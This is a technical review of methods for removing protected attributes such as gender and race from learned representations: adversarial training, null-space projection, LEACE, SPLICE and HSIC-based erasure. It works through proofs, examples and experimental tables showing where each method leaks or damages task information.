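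The largest test, an automated search by Cerrato and colleagues, took about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 fits of automated attackers across the eight methods and six datasets. They chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the task, then retrained it with eleven values of the fairness weight, from zero to the maximum. For each representation, a program searched over preprocessing steps, types of classifier and their settings to find the best predictor of A, then tested that predictor on held-out people. Hiding A from this search is much harder than hiding it from one hand-picked probe.

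The results depended largely on the type of encoder. Four methods add random noise to the vectors or quantize them, rounding each number to one of a few values. At high fairness weights, attackers on these representations performed close to chance. The other four methods, including gradient reversal, are deterministic and keep full precision, and they leaked the attribute at many or all weights. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, gradient reversal gave the best combination of accurate and equal decisions of all eight methods, yet attackers could still recover race from its vectors. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that decisions can look fair because the task classifier is weak. When A and Y are correlated, a classifier that predicts Y poorly will also tend to treat the groups more alike.

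Noise and rounding may not fully explain the difference in leakage, because the methods also differ in what they train the encoder to minimise. One of the quantized methods is a noisy method with the randomness removed, and recovery of the attribute was also close to chance, so rounding can work without noise. One leaky method and one noisy method penalise the same measure of distance between the groups' vectors, which suggests that the type of encoder matters. Noise and rounding can also destroy useful information, and the deterministic methods generally predicted the task more accurately.

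### Can a deterministic network remove the attribute?

Cerrato and colleagues explain the split with a theorem. A neural network layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and then applies an activation function to each number separately. The theorem says that if the network is deterministic and its activation function is one-to-one, so that different inputs always give different outputs, then

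I(Z; A) = I(X; A)

at every layer, where I is mutual information. If this is right, such a network can't remove anything about A, however long the developer trains it.

The proof depends on the whole network being one-to-one. It correctly shows that someone with Z could then, in principle, recover X, so any predictor of A from X gives an equally good predictor of A from Z.

A one-to-one activation function does not make a layer one-to-one, because the weights can merge different inputs. For example, a layer that adds two features and applies tanh, an S-shaped activation function, maps both (1, 2) and (2, 1) to tanh(3). Or suppose the first feature depends on the group and the second does not. A layer with weights 0 and 1 outputs only tanh of the second feature, so Z is independent of A even though X is not. This layer still satisfies the conditions on the activation function and on determinism.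 Cerrato and colleagues say their result holds even when a layer has fewer outputs than inputs, but this is impossible for continuous data, because any continuous function from a region of a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one must merge some points.

The theorem is closer to the truth for real datasets, which contain a finite number of people. If the weights are arbitrary decimals, two different applicants will hardly ever produce exactly the same output, even in a narrow layer. A lookup table from outputs to groups would then reveal the group of everyone in the dataset. The table would be useless for predicting a new applicant's group, because that requires a pattern that carries over from one person to another. Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge that even when the information is still present, a classifier may do worse on Z than on X if the encoder has moved the groups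 closer together.

They also acknowledge that computers round numbers. The sigmoid, another common activation function, never reaches 1 in theory, but in standard double precision a computer returns exactly 1 for any input above about 37, so those inputs can't be told apart from the output. Quantized methods round deliberately and much more coarsely. The theorem also excludes encoders that add noise, and activation functions such as ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero.

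When Cerrato and colleagues reran gradient reversal with ReLU, to which the theorem does not apply, the attackers still recovered A. The leak in that network must therefore have another cause, and a likely one is that training tests the representation against only one adversary. They also point out that when the data are discrete, I(Z; A) can take only finitely many values, even with ReLU. A small change to the weights usually leaves it unchanged and so gives training no direction to follow. Developers therefore have to minimise a substitute, such as the adversary's loss.

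Balunović and colleagues show that even one-to-one encoders can hide the attribute if each group has its own encoder. Each vector then corresponds to one possible record in group 0 and another in group 1. If those two records are about equally common in their groups, the vector gives little indication of which group the person belongs to. On the Adult dataset, an attacker predicted the group with 59.6% accuracy. But the method requires knowing each person's group to encode their record, which may be illegal or impractical for a lender.

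### Adversarial removal in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still finds attributes that survive adversarial training, including one result that closely parallels the tweet experiment. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) tried to remove gender from the vectors that face recognition systems store for each person, without retraining the system. In one variant of their method, the adversary's balanced accuracy never exceeded 51.8% at any of four weights. A new attacker scored at least 62.2% on the same models, enough for a 24-point gap between the groups' rates. The adversary in this variant had received vectors with random noise added, while the attacker received them without it. The same problem could affect the noisy methods that did well in Cerrato and colleagues' tests. If a developer attacks the noisy vectors but releases the noiseless ones, the test doesn't show how much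 can be recovered from the released vectors.

Two earlier adversarial methods for faces did worse in the same comparison. One of them, PASS, trains against several adversaries and retrains them one at a time, so the others keep penalising the directions the encoder used before. At every setting of both methods, the best of four kinds of attacker scored above 70% on gender.

The final version of TEMPER did much better. It reduces each vector from 512 numbers to as few as 12, starts training from the directions in which faces vary most, and penalises changes to the similarity between two pictures of the same person. At one setting, the best attacker scored at most 52.5% on gender. The system then recognised 82.4% of genuine matches, compared with 97.6% for the original vectors, when both wrongly accepted one in a thousand pairs of different people. TEMPER is deterministic, so these results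 also count against the idea that only noise or rounding can remove an attribute. With 42 numbers per vector and the same training objective, starting from the directions of greatest variation instead of random weights reduced leakage from 65.8% to 51.7%.

The low scores depended partly on the attackers' training data. Öztürk and colleagues had trained the attackers on one collection of faces and tested them on others. When they trained new attackers on half of the people in a test collection and attacked the other half, leakage of ethnicity at one setting rose from 36.2% to 53.4% (chance among four groups is 25%). Leakage of gender stayed near chance at one of the strongest settings and rose slightly above it at another. Tests with attackers trained on a different collection had understated the leak, which is the reason for caution about the failed transfers in Barrett and colleagues' study.

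Some leakage is unavoidable in face recognition. A vector that identifies a person also determines that person's gender, so no method can make the vector independent of gender and still recognise faces perfectly. The researchers therefore count only attacks on people whom the attacker has not seen with a label.

Sinigaglia and colleagues abandon the adversary, arguing that its guarantees are tied to the particular adversary used in training. They instead penalise the encoder when either group's vectors depart from a standard normal distribution. If both groups matched that distribution exactly, the vectors would be independent of the attribute. On Adult, deep attackers scored 56.6% and 57.5% against two versions of this approach, which predicted income with 85.0% accuracy. Those scores are far lower than the 84.6% and 85.2% for the attacks on LAFTR and MaxEnt-ARL, but they measure only what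 these attackers recovered, so a better classifier could recover more.

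## When a probe learns correlated features instead of the attribute

Many removal methods train a probe to predict the protected attribute from a representation, then remove the features the probe uses. This works only if those features encode the attribute itself. Protected attributes are often correlated with task labels. For example, most nurses are women, so a probe can predict gender from biographies fairly well by identifying nurses. Removing the features that such a probe uses damages the information about profession and may leave information about gender behind.

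Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can learn correlated features even when it could predict the attribute perfectly without them. They count a feature as belonging to the attribute if changing the attribute would change the feature. For simplicity, they treat all other features as task features, and they call a task classifier clean if it uses no attribute features.

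### Why a probe uses features it does not need

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a representation of two numbers, one for gender and one for profession. To add numbers to their example, suppose the gender value is positive for women and negative for men, and the profession value is positive for nurses and negative for surgeons. Written as (gender, profession), the data contain women nurses at (1, 1), women surgeons at (3, −1), men surgeons at (−1, −1) and men nurses at (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the gender value identifies everyone's gender correctly.

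The proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest person. The gender-only probe has a margin of 1. A probe that gives gender and profession equal weight also classifies everyone correctly, and its margin is √2 (about 1.41), the largest possible for a linear probe here. Training therefore selects this probe, even though using profession doesn't make it more accurate.

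By the general lemma, the maximum-margin probe always gives some weight to the task features if two conditions hold. The attribute features must separate the groups perfectly, and the task features must also separate the groups among the people nearest to the clean probe's boundary. To prove this, Kumar and colleagues tilt the clean boundary slightly towards the task features. This moves the nearest people further from the boundary and leaves everyone else outside the original margin, so the margin grows. Because the second condition applies only to the nearest people, it can hold even when the attribute and the task label are uncorrelated overall, as they are in the example if the four kinds of people are equally common.

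### Null-space projection

Iterative null-space projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes an attribute from a finished representation by repeating three steps.

1. Train a linear probe to predict A from Z. Its weights define a direction, w, which the developer scales to length 1.
2. Subtract from each vector its component in that direction: z′ = z − (w · z)w. The probe now gives everyone the same score.
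3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors and repeat, until no new probe beats chance.

In the example, w gives equal weight to gender and profession. Removing the component along w changes the profession value to half of (profession − gender). The table shows how this affects a clean profession classifier, which labels people nurses when their profession value is positive. The table also includes two more kinds of people, whose presence does not change the probe.

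| Person | Gender and profession values | Profession value after one step | Clean classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | (1, 1) | 0 | Undecided |
| Woman, nurse | (3, 1) | −1 | Surgeon (wrong) |
| Woman, surgeon | (3, −1) | −2 | Surgeon |
| Man, surgeon | (−1, −1) | 0 | Undecided |
| Man, surgeon | (−3, −1) | 1 | Nurse (wrong) |
| Man, nurse | (−3, 1) | 2 | Nurse |

The classifier did not depend on gender before the projection, but it does afterwards. A second step makes things worse because it removes the only remaining direction, which still reveals the gender of most of these people, and moves everyone to (0, 0).

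Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this. Whenever the lemma's conditions hold, the first step mixes the attribute features with the task features, and later steps cannot separate them because each projection permanently discards a direction. In the extreme case where the probe uses only task features, the first step damages those features and leaves the attribute untouched. Each step also shortens the vectors if they still vary along the new probe's direction, so enough steps can destroy all the information in them.

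### Why an adversary may prefer the wrong encoder

The second theorem concerns adversarial training. Suppose the encoder combines gender and profession into one number, and the data, written as (gender, profession), now contain women nurses at (1, 1), women surgeons at (1, −3), men nurses at (−1, 3) and men surgeons at (−1, −1), all equally common. A clean encoder outputs the profession value. The sign of this value classifies everyone's profession correctly, with a margin of 1, and an adversary that guesses gender from the sign is right half the time.

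Now suppose the encoder outputs 0.9 × profession + 0.44 × gender. Every output keeps its sign, so the profession classifier is still always right and the adversary still scores 50%. But the margin rises to 1.34, so the encoder that uses gender does better on the task classifier's objective. The harm appears when two new people have the same profession value of 0.3 but different genders. A woman with a gender value of 1 gets 0.71 and is classed as a nurse, while a man with a gender value of −1 gets −0.17 and is classed as a surgeon.

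Kumar and colleagues prove that such an encoder exists whenever the attribute features separate the people nearest the clean task classifier's boundary by task label. If those features also meet further conditions on how strongly they predict the task, this encoder scores better than a clean one on the combined objective of adversarial training. Training would then move away from a clean encoder even if it reached one.

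### What the proofs assume

Both theorems assume that the original representation is frozen and everything after it is linear, that attribute and task features occupy separate coordinates, and that training maximizes the margin. Logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin solution only with unlimited training on perfectly separable data, and real groups are rarely separable.

The lemma shows that even ideal features, with separate coordinates that should make a clean probe easier to learn, do not guarantee one. But it establishes only that the weight on the task features is not zero. If that weight were tiny, a few projection steps might do little harm. The adversarial theorem is also limited, because its adversary uses only the sign of one number. A more flexible adversary might distinguish the two encoders, and a freely trained encoder might reach a solution outside the theorem's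 linear family.

Later experiments support the worry about real probes. *Probing the Probes* (2025) collected examples that a linear probe had wrongly marked as containing a concept, and trained a second probe to detect what those errors had in common. Comparing the two probes indicated that accurate probes often relied heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) is more reassuring about moderate correlations. Its probes identified known concepts about equally well until the correlation between pairs of concepts in the training data reached 0.5, and then got worse. If two labels are each evenly split, a correlation of 0.5 means they agree for 75% of people.

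### Experiments with clean classifiers

Kumar and colleagues tested removal on four datasets. The two sets of tweets came from the same sources as Elazar and Goldberg's.

| Data | Task | Attribute to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of sentences (MultiNLI) | Does the second contradict the first? | Negation words in the second sentence |
| Tweets | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
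| Tweets | Is the sentiment positive? | Author's race |
| Synthetic text | Does it contain number words? | Length |

They resampled each dataset to vary κ, the share of examples in which the task label and the attribute agree (women who are nurses and men who are surgeons, in the earlier example). At κ = 0.5 the two are unrelated, and at κ = 1 each determines the other.

The researchers trained a task classifier on examples with only one value of the attribute, such as tweets by women, so that the attribute could not help it predict the label. They then froze the classifier and applied null-space projection to its representation. Because the classifier did not use the attribute, a method that removed only the attribute should have left its accuracy unchanged.

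On the synthetic text, task accuracy eventually fell to chance at every value of κ, and it fell faster when κ was higher. Except when κ was 0.5, it also fell to chance on the sentence pairs and below 60% on the tweets. The probes' scores suggest that accuracy fell because the probes used task features, which the projection then removed. When κ was 0.5, the first probe on the sentence pairs scored about 50%, as it should if the representation contained nothing about negation. At higher values, its accuracy rose with κ.

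On the synthetic text, stopping early, the usual remedy, could leave the classifier worse than it was at the start. At κ = 0.8, when task accuracy first dropped, changing the length of a text changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. Retraining the task classifier after every projection reduced the damage, though accuracy still fell by more than 20% on three of the datasets when κ exceeded 0.8. Contrary to the theory, the vectors in the real datasets became shorter but did not shrink to zero. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the vectors also contained features unrelated to the attribute, which the probes therefore did not remove.

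### A probe score that matches the label correlation

Developers usually want the probe to score 50% after removal, but if A and Y are correlated, it may score higher even when the attribute features are completely removed. Suppose κ is 0.8, both labels are evenly split, and an encoder keeps only each person's profession. A probe that guesses "woman" for nurses and "man" for surgeons still scores 80%, even though the gender features were successfully removed.

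A probe that predicts gender no better than profession alone does not show that gender was removed. Suppose profession predicts gender correctly for 80% of people, and the encoder also keeps a separate gender signal that is right for 80%, with errors unrelated to profession. When profession and the signal agree, the best probe follows them, which makes it right for 64% of all people. They disagree for 32%, where the probe can only guess and gets half right, adding 16 points. Its total accuracy is therefore 80%, the same as with profession alone. Yet among nurses, the signal marks 80% of the women and 20% of the men as women, so an employer could use it to treat nurses differently by gender.

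A balanced accuracy of 80% allows a 60-point gap in approval rates whether the probe relied on gender or on profession, so the source of the accuracy makes no difference to demographic parity. The source does matter when a developer wants to keep profession and remove only gender, which is what Kumar and colleagues mean by successful removal. In their adversarial training on sentence pairs, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at a level that tracked κ, so no one could tell from it whether information about negation words remained.

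### The spuriousness score

To measure whether a classifier depends on the attribute, Kumar and colleagues look at its accuracy on the minority examples, those that break the correlation, such as men who are nurses and women who are surgeons. A classifier that uses gender as a shortcut to profession will do badly on them. The spuriousness score of a classifier f is

ψ(f) = |1 − Acc_f / Acc*|,

where Acc_f is its accuracy on these examples and Acc* is that of a clean classifier. If the clean classifier is right about 85% of them and f about 68%, the score is |1 − 68/85| = 0.20. A score of 0 means that the two are equally accurate.

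The score can mislead when removal has made the classifier less accurate overall. If f is also right about 68% of the majority examples, it may not use gender at all, but its score is still 0.20. Developers should therefore report accuracy on both kinds of examples. The score also needs a good estimate of Acc*, which comes from a classifier trained on only part of the data. On the synthetic text, the researchers could test the classifier more directly by changing the attribute and observing its predictions. The spuriousness score correlated with this more direct measure at 0.83 and 0.95, which is encouraging, but the p-values imply only about six data points for each correlation.

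Adversarial training lowered the spuriousness score on the sentence pairs at every value of κ but left it well above zero. It made no significant difference on either set of tweets. On the synthetic text, it produced a nonzero score, whereas ordinary training produced a score of 0.

Kumar and colleagues propose a simple check for any removal method. If the method is given a clean classifier, it should not produce one that uses the attribute. Null-space projection failed this check, and so did adversarial training, which raised the spuriousness scores of initially clean classifiers. The evidence against adversarial training is less direct because the procedure also retrained the task classifier on correlated data, and ordinary training on those data might have raised the scores too.

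### Control tasks

Control tasks address a different problem, that a probe may have memorised its answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels as a comparison. For parts of speech, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and uses that label wherever the word appears in the text (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025). A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang found that, when identifying parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

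Selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on real and random labels, is not always a reliable guide. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe tested, but other experiments in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper's explanation is that random labels do not stop a probe from drawing on information in the representation.

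For fairness audits, the larger problem is that random labels are unrelated to the task. With the encoder that keeps only profession and κ = 0.8, the gender probe scores 80% and the control probe about 50%, so selectivity is about 30 points although the encoder kept no gender features. When A and Y are correlated, it is therefore unsafe to infer from high selectivity that the representation genuinely encodes the property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents high selectivity as a sign of this.

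A better control leaves the suspected shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes a language model's internal vectors at successive positions in its reasoning, where position alone helps predict the answer. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, so a control probe can still learn from position but from nothing else. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control.

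The same idea would work for gender and profession, with a second probe trained as a control on gender labels shuffled among people in the same profession. Accuracy can miss a difference between the two probes that AUC reveals. For the encoder that keeps an extra gender signal, both probes have 80% accuracy, but the AUC is about 0.90 for the real probe and about 0.80 for the control.

### Removal methods that try to spare the task

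In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) train probes for the attribute and the task together and require the attribute and task directions to be perpendicular. They remove a direction only if it predicts the attribute better than the task. When they repeated the clean-classifier check on sentence pairs, with a final "!!" as the attribute, theirs was the only method that did not reduce accuracy.

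They also trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in photographs, with sex as the attribute to remove. In the training data, hair colour and sex agreed for 90% of people, and in the test data they were unrelated. The table averages the accuracy of the two groups on each side. The LEACE method prevents any linear classifier from predicting the attribute.

| Method | Groups that fit the training pattern | Groups that break it |
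|---|---|---|
| No removal | 95.8% | 62.1% |
| Adversarial training | 96.0% | 63.2% |
| Null-space projection | 59.0% | 87.0% |
| LEACE | 61.4% | 85.6% |
| Joint subspace estimation | 91.6% | 78.1% |

Adversarial training changed almost nothing. Null-space projection and LEACE reversed the disadvantage, as in the nurse and surgeon example, where one projection caused errors about women nurses and men surgeons.

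LEACE does not train a probe, so a badly learned probe cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose 80% of women and 20% of men in the data are nurses and the rest are surgeons, and the profession value is 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. The value averages 0.6 for women and −0.6 for men. To make these averages equal without removing the profession value entirely, a method must lower women's values relative to men's, which puts female nurses below male nurses. Demographic parity requires this kind of adjustment whenever decisions depend on profession, but a developer who wants gender to have no influence on the predictions would consider it a mistake.

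*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, a method that aims for both protection and accuracy. Like LEACE, SPLICE changes the vectors so that their covariance with A is zero, but it also keeps their covariance with Y exactly the same. SPLICE gave higher overall and worst-group accuracy than LEACE on online biographies, where A was gender and Y was whether the person is a professor, when A and Y were strongly correlated.

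This advantage disappears if the user trains a new linear classifier on the vectors without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The researchers prove that SPLICE and LEACE then lead to identical predictions. A bank that buys the vectors and fits its own model in this way gains nothing from using SPLICE instead of LEACE. The choice matters more when the final layer stays fixed, as it usually does in a large language model.

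Some newer methods, such as *MANCE* (Avitan, 2026), still take their directions from a classifier. MANCE repeatedly changes the vectors according to the classifier's predictions of the attribute, but only in directions in which natural representations vary. This restriction should reduce damage to other information, and Avitan reports state-of-the-art results against nonlinear attackers. But it does not stop the classifier from relying on task features, so MANCE still needs the clean-classifier check.

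Average task accuracy is a poor substitute for that check. On the same kind of biographies, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports that three kinds of attackers predicted gender at most 3.1 points more accurately than always guessing the larger group, while accuracy at predicting profession stayed between 73.3% and 75.4%. These results are good, but they do not show which people the remaining errors affect. In the hair colour experiment, null-space projection lowered average accuracy only from 79% to 73%, but accuracy for the groups that fit the training pattern fell by 37 points.

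## Protection against linear classifiers and against all classifiers

For most removal methods, the only evidence that they hide the protected attribute is experimental. LEACE, one of the methods in the hair colour experiment, also has a proof that linear predictors can get no information about the attribute from the vectors. The proof is correct, but it covers a narrower set of decisions and people than the word "linear" suggests. Methods that try to stop every classifier have improved greatly as of 2026, but none has a comparable proof.

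### Linear guardedness

A linear predictor multiplies each number in the representation Z by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant b, which gives b + w·Z. Training chooses the weights that minimise a loss. The usual losses, such as log loss and squared error, are convex, meaning that the loss at the average of two predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. Z linearly guards the attribute A if, for every convex loss,

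lowest E[loss(b + w·Z, A)] over all b and w = lowest E[loss(b, A)] over all b.

A representation is protected against linear classifiers when no linear predictor of the group does better than the best single guess for everyone. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this is true exactly when the average vector is the same in every group.

Equal averages are enough because a linear predictor's average prediction in a group is its prediction for that group's average vector. If the groups have the same average vector, they also have the same average prediction, c. Because the loss is convex, always predicting the constant c gives an expected loss no higher than the linear predictor's.

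For the converse, take logistic regression with all weights at zero, so that everyone gets the probability p, the share of people in group 1. The slope of the log loss with respect to the weights is then

−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the groups' average vectors. If these differ, the slope is not zero, and a small change to the weights lowers the loss.

The definition leaves out the error rate, which is not a convex loss. Belrose and colleagues describe equal averages as "statistical parity" for linear classifiers, but their proof concerns average scores, while a bank approves people whose scores exceed a cutoff. Suppose Z is a single number that equals 0 for everyone in group 0, 1 for 99% of group 1, and −99 for the rest of group 1. Both groups average 0, so Z linearly guards A. But a bank that approves everyone with Z above 0.5 approves 99% of group 1 and nobody in group 0.

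### How LEACE works

LEACE makes the groups' average vectors equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. With two groups, it takes four steps.

1. Whiten the vectors. Subtract the overall average, then rescale and mix the coordinates so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated.
2. Find the direction that covaries with A. This is the direction from one group's average to the other's in the whitened coordinates.
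3. Remove each vector's component along that direction, which makes the two averages equal.
4. Undo the whitening and add the overall average back.

If μ is the overall average, W the whitening matrix and u the direction from step 2, with length 1, the whole procedure is

r(z) = z − W⁻¹uuᵀW(z − μ).

Whitening lets LEACE keep useful information that a plain projection would delete. Suppose the groups are equally large and the first number in each vector is 1 or −1, regardless of group. The second number equals the first plus 1 in group 1, and the first minus 1 in group 0. Only the second number's average differs between the groups, so a plain projection sets it to 0 for everyone. LEACE instead replaces it with a copy of the first number, which is the part unrelated to the group. The average squared change to the vectors is 1 with LEACE and 2 with the plain projection. Belrose and colleagues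 prove that no map that multiplies each vector by a matrix and adds a constant can equalise the group averages with a smaller change.

LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than null-space projection. To erase 18 part-of-speech categories from the vectors of BERT, a language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Null-space projection removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the categories better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE also needs group labels only for fitting, so a credit bureau could apply the fitted map to new applicants without knowing their groups.

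### Guaranteed on the fitting data only

LEACE estimates averages and covariances from a sample, and its guarantee holds for that sample. A fully trained logistic probe must therefore give everyone in the sample the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. This result confirms only that the software did the algebra correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result is true by construction and provides no evidence about new data.

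Sampling error leaves a small difference between the groups' averages on new people. He and colleagues show that its squared size, in whitened coordinates, is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of coordinates and n is the number of people in the fitting sample. If the groups are equally large and the vectors are roughly normal, the best linear attacker is right about new people with probability about Φ(√(d/n)). For vectors of 768 numbers, that probability is 61% after fitting on 10,000 people and 53.5% after fitting on 100,000. Nonlinear attackers can do much better. On new photographs of faces, He and colleagues report AUCs of 0.54 to 0.55 for linear attackers and 0.86 to 0.90 for neural networks.

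### Equal averages in a hundred dimensions

A nonlinear attacker can recover a lot about group membership even when the groups' averages match perfectly. Suppose Z has 100 independent, normally distributed coordinates, all with mean 0, and each has a standard deviation of 1 in group 0 and 2 in group 1. LEACE would leave these vectors unchanged because the averages are already equal.

| Attack | Balanced accuracy |
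|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50% |
| Best cutoff on any weighted sum of the coordinates | 58% |
| Distance from zero, using one coordinate | 66% |
| Length of the vector, using 10 coordinates | 93% |
| Length of the vector, using all 100 | over 99.999% |

Any weighted sum of the coordinates has mean 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation is twice as large in group 1. The cutoff that best separates the groups is 1.36 times group 0's standard deviation, which 9% of group 0 and 25% of group 1 exceed. A linear rule can therefore produce a 16-point gap in approval rates, even though logistic regression predicts group membership no better than chance.

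The length of the vector combines weak evidence of a person's group from every coordinate. Lengths cluster tightly around 10 in group 0 and 20 in group 1, so a cutoff of 13.6 puts about one person in a million in the wrong group. A bank that used this cutoff to decide loans would approve almost everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other.

### Word embeddings after debiasing

Researchers met this kind of problem early on with word embeddings, vectors that represent the meanings of words. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues identified a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she" and removed it from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". They measured bias as the component along that direction, and by that measure the bias was gone.

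Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether a classifier could still recover the gender associations from debiased word vectors. They took the 5,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards either gender before debiasing, and trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them to predict which gender each had leaned towards. On the other 4,000, the classifier was correct for about 89% of the debiased vectors, compared with 98% of the originals. Words with the same stereotype had stayed close together, so a word's association could still be inferred from its neighbours.

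This does not contradict the theorem behind LEACE, because Bolukbasi and colleagues had not equalised the average vectors of the two sets of words. Their mistake was to measure bias only along the direction they had removed, where it had to be zero. Testing LEACE with a linear probe on the data used to fit it has the same flaw.

### Classifiers with more than two outputs

Linear guardedness protects even less when a classifier chooses among several options. Suppose Z is 0 for everyone in group 0, and 1 or −1 equally often in group 1. A classifier gives each person a score of 2Z for surgeon, −2Z for nurse and 1 for teacher, then picks the highest. The average score for each profession is the same in both groups, as linear guardedness requires. But the classifier's choice reveals the group, because it labels everyone in group 0 a teacher and everyone in group 1 a surgeon or a nurse.

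Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell pointed out in 2023 that a second classifier can recover the erased attribute if it is trained on the probabilities that a multiclass logistic regression outputs, a limitation that Belrose and colleagues acknowledge. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the attribute stays hidden from yes-or-no classifiers, but under assumptions that equal averages alone do not guarantee. Without those assumptions, a classifier's decisions can still reveal the attribute, as they did at the bank that approved 99% of one group and none of the other.

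Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on online biographies, with gender as the attribute and 28 professions as the task. They measured the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised members of a profession, combining the professions with a root mean square. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the profession classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. A bureau's customers would fit their own classifiers, so the larger gap is the better guide to what would happen in use. (Even complete independence from gender would not guarantee a gap of zero, because the measure compares people within the same profession.)

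### Erasing nonlinear information

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can feasibly edit a representation to stop every nonlinear attacker from recovering an attribute without destroying useful information, unless they know in detail how the data were generated. They reason that erasing an attribute is probably at least as hard as extracting it, and extraction could be very hard if the representation contains the attribute in encrypted form.

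Some earlier methods computed nonlinear features of the vectors, such as squares and products, and applied a linear method to them. In the hundred-dimension example, erasing differences in the average squares would remove the difference in spread. But this protects only against linear classifiers trained on those same features.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* presents a more general method, Obliviator, which minimises the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence of any shape. With two groups, HSIC compares the similarity of people's vectors within each group to their similarity between groups, where similarity falls smoothly with distance. In the hundred-dimension example, two members of group 0 are typically 14 units apart, two members of group 1 are 28 apart, and people from different groups are 22 apart. HSIC detects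 these differences even though the groups' averages are equal. With suitable similarity measures, the true value of HSIC is zero only if Z and A are independent.

Obliviator repeats two steps.

1. Train a small neural network that transforms the vectors to reduce their HSIC with A, while keeping their HSIC high with the original vectors, the current round's input and, if available, the task label.
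2. Look for smooth functions of the new vectors that covary strongly with the information worth keeping but not with A. The values of these functions become the vectors for the next round.

The researchers tried erasing everything in one step with a single network, but the attribute remained partly recoverable.

They measured the tradeoff on DeepMoji's vectors for tweets, with race as the protected attribute and sentiment as the task. They varied how strongly race and sentiment were linked by changing the mix of races among happy and sad tweets. The table compares the original vectors with vectors from which attackers could predict race with only 55% accuracy.

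| Racial mix within each sentiment | Sentiment accuracy, before and after | Gap in positive predictions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 75.4%, 74.5% | 10.8, 2.4 points |
| 60/40 | 75.6%, 69.6% | 22.7, 6.0 points |
| 70/30 | 74.2%, 62.8% | 31.1, 6.5 points |
| 80/20 | 72.4%, 57.8% | 37.5, 6.7 points |

Erasure removed almost none of the useful signal when race and sentiment were unrelated, but most of it when they were strongly linked. The researchers attribute this loss to biased estimates of dependence in skewed samples. The link itself probably contributes too, because in such samples anything that predicts sentiment well also predicts race.

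### Reconstruction plus independence

The method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, from October 2026, is simpler. An encoder turns each vector Z into an erased vector Z′, and a decoder tries to reconstruct Z from Z′ and the person's group. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(Z′, A).

Because the decoder receives the group separately, Z′ does not need to contain it. Reconstruction pushes the encoder to keep everything else, so the method needs no task labels.

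In the researchers' comparison on BERT's vectors for biographies, profession accuracy was about 80% with the original vectors. It was about 74% after erasure that left attackers able to predict gender with about 56% accuracy. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator retained 61% profession accuracy when it used profession labels and 56% when it did not. Much of the accuracy Obliviator lost was therefore due to its method and could have been kept while hiding gender equally well.

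The paper also proves that if reconstruction is perfect and Z′ is independent of A, then Z′ contains as much information about Z as any independent representation can. The proof also assumes that everything in Z apart from the attribute is independent of the attribute, which is unlikely for gender and profession. More importantly, because the proof assumes that Z′ is independent of A, it shows that successful erasure would preserve useful information, but not that training achieves erasure. The researchers say explicitly that training may not achieve it.

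### Several attackers instead of one

Whether training achieved erasure therefore has to be tested experimentally. The researchers used three families of classifier to try to predict the protected group from the erased vectors, and compared each classifier's accuracy with that of always guessing the larger group.

| Predictor | Biographies, gender | Mention tweets, race | Sentiment tweets, race |
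|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the larger group | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Four-layer network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

The baseline for the sentiment tweets, which look safest, is misleading because the groups differ in size. Suppose 26.2% of all tweets contained a mark that only the larger group used, and the rest came equally from both groups and gave no clue to which. The most accurate attacker would be right about every marked tweet and half of the others, which gives 26.2% + 36.9% = 63.1%, the same as the baseline. Yet a rule that approved only marked tweets would approve 42% of the larger group and none of the smaller one. Balanced accuracy would reveal this difference if the attacker were trained to maximise it.

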